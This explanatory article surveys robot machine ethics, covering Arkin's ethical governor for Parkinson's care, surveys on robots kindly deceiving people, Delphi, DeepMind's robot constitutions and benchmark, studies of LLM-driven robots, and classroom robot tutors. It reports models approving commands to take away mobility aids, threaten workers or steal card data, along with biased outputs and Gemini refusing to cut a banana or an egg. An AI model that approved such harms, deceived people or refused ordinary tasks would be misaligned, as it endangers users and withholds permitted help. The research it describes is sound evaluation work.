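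It is also unclear whether anyone's moral norms changed. The man in the video seemed to know the laboratory, so a viewer who heard him give the order might reasonably conclude that the computer was broken or due for disposal, and still believe just as firmly that people shouldn't wreck valuable equipment. Jackson and Williams list several such inferences and propose interviews to find out which ones people draw. Their study measured questionnaire answers, so it can't show that anyone would treat a computer, or a person, differently afterwards.

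The problem is worth fixing even if the effect turns out to be smaller. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams have the robot reason morally about each possible meaning of an ambiguous order before it replies. In the example with the two computers, both meanings lead to damage, so the robot doesn't need to ask which one the man meant.

The robot would still have to decide how to word its refusal. In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams suggest that "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" sounds more natural than a refusal that mentions only these two computers or one that covers damage to anything. They also consider a rebuke, or a pointed question such as whether the person really wants the robot to knock over a computer. Such replies might reinforce the norm instead of weakening it. But if the computer was due for disposal, a robot that chose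 the rebuke would have criticized its owner without good reason.

### Arkin's governor, from weapons to Parkinson's disease

The robots described so far respond to what someone says to them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used software designed for weapons to build a robot meant to monitor a conversation between two people and step in when the exchange goes wrong.

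Arkin and his colleagues described the original ethical governor in 2009. It checks any lethal action that an autonomous military robot proposes against constraints taken from international humanitarian law. Its only positive response is to set a variable that permits the robot to fire. Like the Bristol group's ethical layer, it is a separate module that can stop the rest of the software from acting, but it can't propose a better action.

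The new setting was the care of people in the early stages of Parkinson's disease. Many of them lose control of their facial muscles and look blank whatever they feel, a symptom known as facial masking. Caregivers misread them, the relationship suffers, and the patient may feel ashamed. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) aimed to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver.

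A mediator needs more than a yes or no, so they replaced the constraints with if-then rules that each lead to something the robot can say or do. The software turns readings from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat into true-or-false statements such as "the patient's voice is over the threshold". Six rules use these statements.

| What triggers the rule | What the robot may say |
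|---|---|
| The patient shouts, swears repeatedly, or talks over the caregiver (three rules) | "Let's calm down now." |
| The patient is quiet for too long | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
| The patient leaves the seat for too long | "Please follow me!" |
| The patient or caregiver is at risk | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

To detect shouting, the system measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and looks for speech that stays well above it. It ignores small acknowledgements like "uh-huh" when it checks for interruptions. It identifies risks from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions. When a rule applies, the robot randomly picks a suitable phrase and gesture, such as turning its head to the patient, and stops using a response that has failed. If several rules apply, safety comes first.

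Five of the six rules apply only to the patient. A caregiver who shouted, swore or interrupted would not trigger any of those five, although Shim and Arkin started from the premise that caregivers misjudge patients. The rules may focus on the patient partly because the researchers based the ones about anger heavily on a manual for a different setting and problem, the outpatient treatment of substance abuse. The manual advises staff to name the unacceptable behaviour and state the consequences if it continues.

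The robot could also apply the rule about silence by mistake, because Parkinson's disease often makes a person's voice softer. Under the rule about the seat, the patient is obliged to stay until the session ends. The Andersons' robot, by contrast, counted a competent adult's refusal as a reason to leave that person alone. Shim and Arkin's rules don't take refusal into account, so their robot would call back a patient who simply wanted to stop.

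The other half of the design is an "ethical adaptor" for subtler problems, described in *Intervening Ethical Governor* (Shim, Arkin and Pettinati, 2017), a page about the project. The adaptor compares the patient's estimated shame or embarrassment with the caregiver's estimated empathy. If the caregiver shows too little empathy, the robot responds with gestures and posture, without speaking. This component does address the caregiver's side of the relationship, but its task is harder than the governor's because it must estimate the feelings of a patient whose face doesn't show them.

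### How people judged the mediator

An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed Shim and Arkin's first set of rules and told them to put safety first, make more use of each patient's medical history, and change the interventions so that they did not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the system accordingly, but being asked "Could you please answer those questions?" could still embarrass someone who is struggling to speak.

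The group then put the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded staged scenes that would trigger it. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and asked them in interviews whether the robot's actions were appropriate. The group drew suggestions for improving the rules from these interviews. But people watching a staged argument have no relationship at stake and can't report what it is like when a robot interrupts their own quarrel with a husband or a nurse. Only a trial with patients and their own caregivers could show whether the robot protects their dignity.

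Pettinati and Arkin (2018), in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, later described a model that identifies what is wrong between the two people and then selects an intervention to improve it. This is closer to the original aim than counting swear words. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin also describes a robot that looks for a mismatch between the two people's emotions, and acknowledges that part of its ethical architecture came from the military project.

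### Whether a robot may deceive someone kindly

A robot that tries to keep people calm and engaged will sometimes do better by misleading them. Arkin and colleagues asked the public and ethics experts when that would be acceptable. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) compares two situations. In one, an older adult gets frustrated while learning to sort pills, and a little deception might help her continue. In the other, a child is losing at the board game Connect Four, and the adult or robot playing against him could lose on purpose or let him cheat.

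One hundred members of the public answered in January 2020, and 22 ethics experts answered the following month. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts said what each of five ethical theories would imply and could answer "uncertain". The theories were utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Kantian ethics (based on duty and respect for persons), social justice theory (based on fairness), and the ethics of care (which starts from people's needs and relationships).

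The researchers looked at a mild case, in which the adult or child had made a single mistake, and a serious one, in which the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly or the child had lost five games in a row. They used McNemar's test, which includes only the respondents who answered differently for the two situations and checks whether they lean one way more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence that they do.

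| Basis of the answers | p-value, mild case | p-value, serious case |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own views | 0.055 | Below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

In the serious case, the public was significantly stricter about deceiving the adult than the child. So were the experts when they applied each of the theories except social justice theory, four in all. In the mild case, the difference was significant only when the experts applied the ethics of care. Chen and colleagues suggest that people become stricter about the pills because serious mistakes with medicine can kill.

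That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The situations differ in the person's age as well as in the danger, and people may find it more acceptable to humour a child than an adult. A version in which the older adult plays Connect Four would have helped separate the effects of age and danger.

The expert figures also rest on very few people. The test gives a p-value of 0.031, the figure for the ethics of care, when six experts answer differently for the two situations, all in the same direction. With twelve tests, there is almost an even chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck, assuming the tests are independent. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004. Only the serious-case results for the public, utilitarianism and the ethics of care would remain significant.

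The experts also answered "uncertain" to 22% of the questions about pills and 38% of those about the game, and the researchers left these answers out of the analysis. If a trained ethicist can't tell what a theory implies about letting a child win a board game, a programmer will struggle to derive a rule from it.

Chen and colleagues ran the survey as part of a project to build a robot that can switch between ethical theories according to the situation. Switching makes little difference when the theories agree, as most of them roughly did about the badly sorted pills. When they disagree, the robot needs a further principle for choosing among them, which none of the five theories supplies.

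## Robots whose moral judgement comes from language models

The robots described so far could each deal with a few kinds of situation their designers had worked out in advance. A robot connected to a language model can respond to almost any situation that someone can put into words, because the model has learned from enormous amounts of text in which people advise, praise and blame one another. Its designers don't have to list the duties or score the outcomes first, but it is much harder to find out why the robot chose what it did.

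In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that engineers can now give a model its rules in English.

Robots also get plans from language models. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan, a method in which engineers give the robot a fixed list of actions, such as "find an apple" or "go to the table", and the model estimates how likely each action is to help with the request. In other systems, the model writes the robot's program code directly. A fixed list limits the robot's movements but not what they are used for, so a robot that can fetch an apple for someone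 can also take away her crutches.

### Connecting a NAO to a language model

By 2023, the Communications Lab at Berlin University of Applied Sciences had connected a NAO, a Pepper and a robotic head called Furhat to ChatGPT, mainly for teaching. AACE's *Meet Humanoid Robots NAO, FURHAT & PEPPER*, an interview with the lab's head, Ilona Buchem, describes all three robots as able to converse by voice in several languages.

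A robot that talks in this way needs several programs working in sequence. Speech recognition turns the person's speech into text for the language model, which for a NAO has to run on another computer. The model returns a reply in text, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, and another program adds gestures. *RoboGesture* (2026) describes a system with the same sequence on a larger humanoid, the Unitree G1. The developers tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to give socially expressive replies.

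Designers have handled gestures in different ways. In *GPT Models Meet Robotic Applications* (2023), GPT-3 writes only the words, and a separate engine picks a gesture from a library to match their meaning. In *A Sign Language Recognition System with Pepper, Lightweight-Transformer, and LLM* (2023), people wrote a description of each of Pepper's built-in gestures, such as tapping its head as if in thought, and the language model marks where in the speech each one belongs. *From Text to Motion* (2023) uses GPT-4 to generate the movements of a humanoid called Alter3. The G1's software also generates new movements, but passes them through a safety filter before the robot carries them out.

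Much of what such a robot does is outside the language model's control. Separate software handles balance and motor control. The model also receives only a transcript of what a person says, and NAO's microphones are poor. If a patient says "I can't take these" and the software transcribes "I can take these", the model will judge the wrong situation, however good its moral judgement is.

In the simplest arrangement, the model controls only what the robot says. A NAO set up this way could tell a patient that a nurse should know about her refusal, but it couldn't notify the nurse unless an engineer had linked the model's output to an e-mail program. Its moral conduct would consist entirely of speech, which can still do harm, for example by persuading someone to skip a dose.

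### Delphi and 1.7 million judgements

Delphi was an early large-scale attempt to teach moral judgement to a language model with no robot body. It takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 with a first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* The fullest account is the journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

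The developers started with a language model of 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) already trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. About 1.5 million came from a single dataset, Social Chemistry. The judgements came from paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans.

Like the Andersons' system, Delphi learned from cases that people had judged. But the Andersons consulted ethicists and extracted a short rule that anyone can read, while Delphi learned from the general public and stores the result in billions of numbers. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed discovering people's moral principles by collecting their judgements and looking for patterns.

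Delphi can take context into account. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Online workers judged 92.8% of its answers correct on 1,000 test examples that it had not seen in training. GPT-4 scored 79.5%. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% after seeing some examples.

Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples (about 1,700), so it probably owed most of its ability to what the underlying model had already learned. GPT-3's large improvement is further evidence of this. These results suggest a more modest conclusion than Jiang and colleagues' claim that models need explicit moral teaching. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 may also reflect training on these particular workers' opinions and ways of answering.

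### Where Delphi went wrong

Visitors to Delphi's public website soon got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and objected only at 15 billion. Within days, the website carried a disclaimer, and visitors later had to accept terms and conditions. The developers also found that Delphi struggled to judge unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

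For the journal article, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.07% of those about groups defined by social and economic position, such as poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have learned both how the world treats poor people and that it should treat them better.

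Delphi's cultural knowledge was patchy. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. A care robot with Delphi's errors would regularly get some residents' customs wrong, even if its average accuracy was high.

Another criticism is that the training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and says that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. A kitchen robot needs to know about the allergy whether or not the advice counts as moral. But it also needs to tell the two cases apart,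 because it should respond differently to a guest who is about to have an allergic reaction and one who is about to break a rule of his own church.

The developers tried two remedies. They retrained Delphi on corrected answers to 78,131 of its visitors' questions, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This cut its disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with written moral rules. It breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the answer that satisfies the most logical connections between these verdicts. For "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid reached a negative verdict, and a person could trace where it came from. It did 3.7% better than the original on deliberately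 provocative questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

Jiang and colleagues say Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. It predicts what a particular group of Americans would say, and the researchers don't claim that those people are right.

### Writing a constitution for a robot

Delphi judged sentences, whereas Sermanet and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted models to judge what a robot should do in a particular room. They study semantic safety, the many common-sense precautions that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. Ordinary collision avoidance can't cover these. They proposed giving the model a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that it reads before each decision.

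To write the rules, the researchers started with photographs of homes and offices taken by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. These scenes were mostly harmless, so they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can interpret images, to generate a change that would introduce a danger, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the change. They then used Gemini to describe several situations in which a robot might encounter the new scene, and to generate good, neutral and bad instructions for each, along with rules against the bad ones. One of the rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

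Whether a robot should do something can depend on the situation. A demolition robot may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table does not.

Sermanet and colleagues also used 338,265 injury cases recorded by American hospital emergency departments in 2023. Gemini turned these short notes into scenes told from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man is slicing carrots in his kitchen, and the question is whether he should forget to use the guard on the slicer. The method can also produce rules from injury reports, but the constitutions generated in their tests came from the pictures, from science-fiction scenarios or directly from a language model. The injury reports supplied test questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of safety questions that also includes the pictures and some science-fiction dilemmas.

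Thousands of separate rules would overlap and conflict. The most successful way of combining them was to go down the list and add a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it didn't conflict ethically with the others. The researchers then had a language model improve the rules one at a time. The model repeatedly generated a case in which following the rule would be wrong and amended the rule to deal with it. For example, a robot that may never injure a human could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law required it to minimise harm instead. After ten rounds, the rules tended to become general and wordy.

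### How well the constitutions worked

In the benchmark, a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's. Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions in two modes. In the normal mode, the model could use its own sense of good and bad to interpret the rules. In the other, they reversed that sense, so that a high score would depend on the rules themselves. Their headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the scores in the two modes.

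| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
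| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the model scored only about four percentage points higher with the best constitution than without one. Some of that gain may come from asking a different question, since the researchers acknowledge that "undesirable" is vaguer than "violates the constitution". The highest score among 339 candidates is also likely to include some luck.

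Amendment considerably raised the score of the 32 generated rules but lowered that of Asimov's laws. The unamended laws did surprisingly well, given that they are only three sentences and notoriously hard to apply. The model presumably supplied the common sense that the laws leave out, which would explain why the laws' score fell by 20 points when the researchers reversed the model's standard of good and bad.

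Long, specific rules were less affected by the reversal. A rule against leaving a fenced area means much the same to any reader, while "do what a good person would do" depends on the reader's idea of a good person. But the constitution with the highest average runs to nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues recommend constitutions because people can read and edit them, but hardly anyone would read this one closely. A robot that had to process it before every action would also react slowly. A set of 32 amended science-fiction rules seems much more practical, averaging 82.3% with only 12,545 characters.

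The researchers also had Gemini check instructions during live video calls. It allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife but objected to using the knife on a hand, citing its rule against harming living things. In another session, it refused to allow cutting the banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. It also refused to cut an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers considered this refusal a moral disagreement, not an error.

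A robot can't rely on its constitution alone, because people can induce robots that run on language models to break their rules. Sermanet and colleagues therefore sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction on its way to the robot's body, much as the Bristol group's ethical layer checked actions. They had not built the whole system, and they say their constitutions are for research only.

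Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The finding about specific rules may still apply to them, because it concerns how much a rule leaves to the model's interpretation.

### Tests with harmful tasks

The benchmark mostly covers ordinary household safety. Azeem and colleagues tested what language models would do when someone wanted a robot to hurt, rob or humiliate a person. They also tested whether the models would treat people differently based on personal details such as religion, nationality or disability.

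A study led by Hundt found that a robot program built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, was less likely to identify Black people as "human" than people of other races, and less likely to pick women than men as "doctors". Later tests of language models covered more of what a social robot might do, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue, and how to help at home. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". One model proposed that a robot should display disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

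For the harmful tasks, the researchers drew on FBI reports and research about how abusers use technology, including spy cameras and tracking devices. They set the tasks in everyday scenes, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) summarises the results:

- Every model failed, and each approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.
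- The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which people who rely on these aids compare to having a leg broken.
- Several models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent, or steal credit card information.

Rating an action "feasible" is different from rating it "acceptable". Briggs and Scheutz had their NAO check separately whether it was able to do something and whether doing it was permissible. A model that rates theft as feasible may be rating only whether the robot is able to do it. That is still a problem if the robot's software treats "feasible" as permission.

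The mobility aids are a harder case than the knife, because removing one is sometimes helpful. A woman who has just sat down may want the robot to put her crutches against the wall. The same movement is abusive if her husband orders it to keep her from leaving. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs information about who wants the crutches moved and whether the woman agrees, and it may have to ask her.

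Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a software company's database of language model weaknesses, lists the affected models as GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but all of these models were available by June 2024. The results show that a model could be good enough to plan a robot's actions and still approve dreadful ones. They don't establish how often a 2026 model would do this, so a company that wants to put one into a robot would have to repeat the tests.

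The researchers want independent safety certification like that used in aviation and medicine. Azeem and colleagues add that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe everywhere, it may be better to approve robots for particular settings. Malle's suggestion that robots learn the norms of one job at a time would suit such a scheme.

### Whether the models understand or only imitate

Newer models often give very good moral advice. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column. But he and his co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that good advice isn't enough to show moral competence.

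According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), some researchers distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that matter morally. A model might perform well by imitating the many discussions of a dilemma in its training text, which these researchers call the facsimile problem. The paper itself argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment with human values.

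To tell the two apart, May and his colleagues propose giving models unfamiliar questions, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They would also vary details that should change the answer and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether the lie is told on a Tuesday should make no difference.

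Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers to moral questions could be highly sensitive to a change as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This would be a serious fault in a robot, because its perception software has to describe each scene to the model in words or some other code, and a trivial difference in that description could decide whether the robot helps.

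Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise the tests used to assess language models' moral judgement. Most tests use tidy stories that already highlight the morally relevant facts, score only the verdict, not the reasoning, and rarely check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. These omissions matter especially for robots, because nobody highlights the relevant facts in a real kitchen, and the robot with the crutches should notice that it doesn't know enough to act. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly object to tests that only measure whether models match human judgements.

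Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both of those papers, has since argued that the pessimism was excessive. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models had covered only about 60 to 75% of these points. But they had been asked for an open-ended answer, which doesn't need to mention every point, while the philosophers had been asked for a list. When Zhu and Lazar gave the models the same task as the philosophers, the models' scores rose sharply.

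| Model | Philosophers' points covered in an open-ended answer | Philosophers' points covered in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific to meet the benchmark's own standard. Rewriting these points raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 percentage points. The philosophers' lists omitted more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' lists omitted of the philosophers' points.

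This is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence of good judgement. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better at listing than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list task evidently doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. According to Promptfoo, Mistral 7B was also among the models that failed the tests with harmful robot tasks. A model can apparently list most of what a philosopher would consider relevant and still approve an act that those considerations rule out. The count of missing points is also questionable, because GPT-5.4 helped to judge it and came out well ahead of every other model.

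*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is also optimistic. It tested whether eight models could identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 situations. The number of features they listed changed significantly with how a situation was presented, but the paper still rated their competence favourably overall.

Part of the disagreement is about what "moral competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Zhu and Lazar make a narrower claim about reasoning. They say models can identify the relevant facts, turn them into moral considerations, weigh these and recommend something sensible. The evidence for the first two abilities is now strong, at least for situations described in writing, but it is weaker for scenes that a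 robot would have to watch. Zhu and Lazar themselves mention EgoNormia, a test of social norms in first-person videos, on which models scored far below humans.

### Compared with robots built by hand

A language model could fill one of the largest gaps in the Andersons' medicine robot, which can't consider why a patient refuses a pill. If she says that a nurse has already given it to her, a model can recognise that this matters and is easy to check, without anyone having added a duty or a number to its program.

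The Andersons can point to the clause that made their robot call a doctor. Bremner and colleagues could formally verify their NAO's priorities in every situation its program could represent, because the program had only a few inputs, each with a few possible values. A robot that accepts ordinary speech can't be checked this way, because nobody can list everything a patient might say to it.

A language model can also explain its verdicts. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini gave a reason, suggested a safer instruction and cited a rule as the basis for its verdict. These citations can show an engineer which rule to rewrite, as the one about the banana does. However, the model generates its explanation in the same way as its verdict, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the cited rule produced the decision. The Bristol robot's log is better evidence because it records the comparisons that determined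 the robot's choice.

A robot could combine the two approaches. A language model could interpret what the patient says and estimate the harm of a missed dose, and a short written rule could then determine whether to notify a doctor. Engineers could verify the rule and record what the model passed to it, but they could not verify the estimate itself. If the model mistook a dangerous refusal for a harmless one, the rule would give the wrong answer.

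## What roboticists found with robots in classrooms

Schools are a hard test of whether a robot can gather the facts its moral rules depend on, because children mumble, whisper, lose interest and get upset. Researchers have tried NAO and similar robots as tutors with thousands of learners. They were mostly studying teaching rather than morality, but treating children well requires the same abilities, such as following what a child says and noticing when something is wrong.

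### What robot tutors achieve

Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues concluded in *Social robots for education* (2018) that robots can improve both what pupils learn and how they feel about learning. They found that robots had done about as well as human tutors on restricted tasks, and attributed this largely to the robots' physical presence.

In a later chapter for the OECD, Belpaeme and Tanaka give the learning gain from that review as d = 0.70. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The chapter cites 0.79 for human tutoring compared with whole-class teaching.

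Robots teach best on restricted tasks, where the topic is narrow and the input is well defined, as with vocabulary drills or quizzes. Children often answer on a touchscreen, so the robot doesn't have to understand speech. It can detect a wrong answer and offer an easier question without any information about the reason for the mistake. A teacher's next step would depend on whether the child misunderstood, wasn't listening or was too unhappy to try.

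The 2019 review *использование социальных роботов на занятиях* ("The use of social robots in lessons") found that robots were mostly used with a small number of pupils, once or a few times, for short tasks that took a lot of preparation. *The use of social robots in classrooms*, a 2021 review of 23 studies in real schools, found that using robots there was feasible, but that long-term interaction was hard to achieve without much human control. The studies didn't show that robots taught better than teachers or other technology, and they only occasionally examined ethics and safety.

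The largest recent analysis is by de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*. They collected 146 studies, 78 of which compared a robot with an alternative. Those 78 studies had 4,819 participants, and how well the robot did depended heavily on the alternative.

| Comparison | Average d in favour of the robot |
|---|---|
| Robot against no teaching | 0.75 |
| Robot against an unrelated task | 0.38 |
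| Robot against a tablet, computer or virtual robot | 0.20 |
| Robot and teacher together against a teacher | 0.88 |
| Robot alone against a teacher | −0.06 |

Belpaeme and Tanaka describe a trial in Iran in which 30 girls learned English from a teacher and a small humanoid robot called Nima, while 16 others had only the teacher. Nima demonstrated pronunciation and gave feedback on exercises. After five weeks, the group with the robot averaged 39.76 on the vocabulary test and the other group averaged 30.50. It's hard to say how much of such a gain comes from the robot itself, because adding a robot also gives the class more help and variety, and a human assistant might have produced the same gain.

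De Winter and colleagues' results also call for caution because they included studies that did not assign pupils to groups at random. The average effect was 0.53 outside Europe but 0.17 within it, and the choice of comparison group doesn't explain the gap. They suspect that some researchers report their results too favourably. As evidence, they had a language model rate the tone of each paper, and papers with larger effects sounded more positive, though that would also be true if every researcher reported honestly.

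Roboticists say robots succeed as assistants because the teacher handles what current robots often can't, such as managing a class, answering a spontaneous question or coping with something unforeseen, while the robot runs the drill. In one under-resourced school, pupils relied on a human moderator because of the robot's Western accent. This division of work is relevant to morality because the teacher also decides whether two children are joking or fighting, which takes far more moral judgement than running the drill.

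### The NAO that taught English words

The European L2TOR project tested NAO as a language tutor in a much larger trial than most. *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019) reports a sample of 194 children. An earlier manuscript of the paper, which is the source of the scores below, reports 192. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so readers could tell if they chose a favourable analysis afterwards.

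The children were Dutch speakers aged five and six. Except for a control group, which danced with the robot and had no lessons, they studied 34 English words such as "three", "behind" and "climbing" in seven one-to-one lessons, each under 20 minutes. In two groups, each child sat on the floor at a tablet with NAO crouching alongside. The robot acted out each English word for one of these groups, for example by swinging its arms for "running", and only pointed for the other. A third group had the same lessons from the tablet, with the robot's voice coming from the loudspeakers while the robot ran the software from inside a large bag.

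| Group | Children | Words translated before | Just after the lessons | Two to five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with acted-out words | 53 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Robot without them | 54 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Tablet only | 53 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Control | 32 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The children learned from the lessons, but slowly. After about two hours of teaching, they could translate roughly four more words than before, while the control group had gained one. The robot had no measurable advantage over the tablet, and its gestures made no difference. The gestures may have been unclear, since NAO had to show "two" by turning its three-fingered hand so that one finger was hidden. The researchers also suspect that the robot distracted children from the tablet, where most of the activity happened. With reliable speech recognition, they could have designed lessons that relied more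 on the robot.

The trial also shows how much the "nearly" autonomous robot relied on people. After NAO asked a child to repeat a word, a researcher sitting behind the child signalled to the software that the child had spoken. In a pilot study without this help, the robot had sometimes praised children who said nothing, and at other times kept waiting after a child had whispered the answer. In the main trial, it praised every attempt, whatever the child said. This was kind to shy five-year-olds learning a new word, but the robot would also have said "Well done!" to a child who said she wanted to go home.

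The researchers also looked after the children. They fetched them from class, encouraged them when they hesitated and paused the lesson if they needed the toilet. Ten children dropped out for reasons that included fussing and shyness. Some children in the tablet group were disappointed because their classmates had a robot, so the researchers arranged a group session with it. Noticing that children felt left out and making up for it is ordinary moral competence, and the robot's software contributed nothing to it.

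### When the novelty wears off

One reason for giving seven lessons was that children's first response to a robot is a poor predictor of how they will respond later. In an earlier two-week field trial by Kanda and colleagues, which the L2TOR manuscript discusses, most children lost interest, perhaps because they had trouble understanding the robot or because the novelty wore off. The children who kept using it in the second week scored higher in English, but they may have kept using it because their English was already better.

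Children don't necessarily stop learning when they lose interest. De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which interventions of one to four weeks had larger effects than shorter ones. Personal attention may also help. Belpaeme and Tanaka describe a two-month trial in two British classrooms, where children learned more about an unfamiliar subject from a robot that used their names and adapted its personality to theirs than from one that didn't.

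Children's interest in a robot can fade, which limits what one-session experiments can show about its moral influence. A child who shares the crayons when a NAO asks on the robot's first day in class may ignore the same request a month later.

### What NAO hears when a child speaks

*Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, published by Kennedy, Lemaignan and colleagues in 2017, measured the speech recognition problem that had led the L2TOR team to use a tablet. The tests used recordings of 11 children, with an average age of 4.9, at a British primary school. The children counted to ten, repeated sentences such as "the horse is in the stable", and retold a picture book in their own words. NAO's microphones and two separate microphones recorded them.

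When the software only had to identify a spoken number from one to ten, it got 61% right using NAO's own microphones and 84% using a studio microphone. The researchers also replayed the recordings from a loudspeaker at various places around the robot. With little background noise, the software recognised 73% of the numbers from 25 cm in front of the robot's face, but only 4% from a metre away. It recognised none from directly beside or behind the robot's head.

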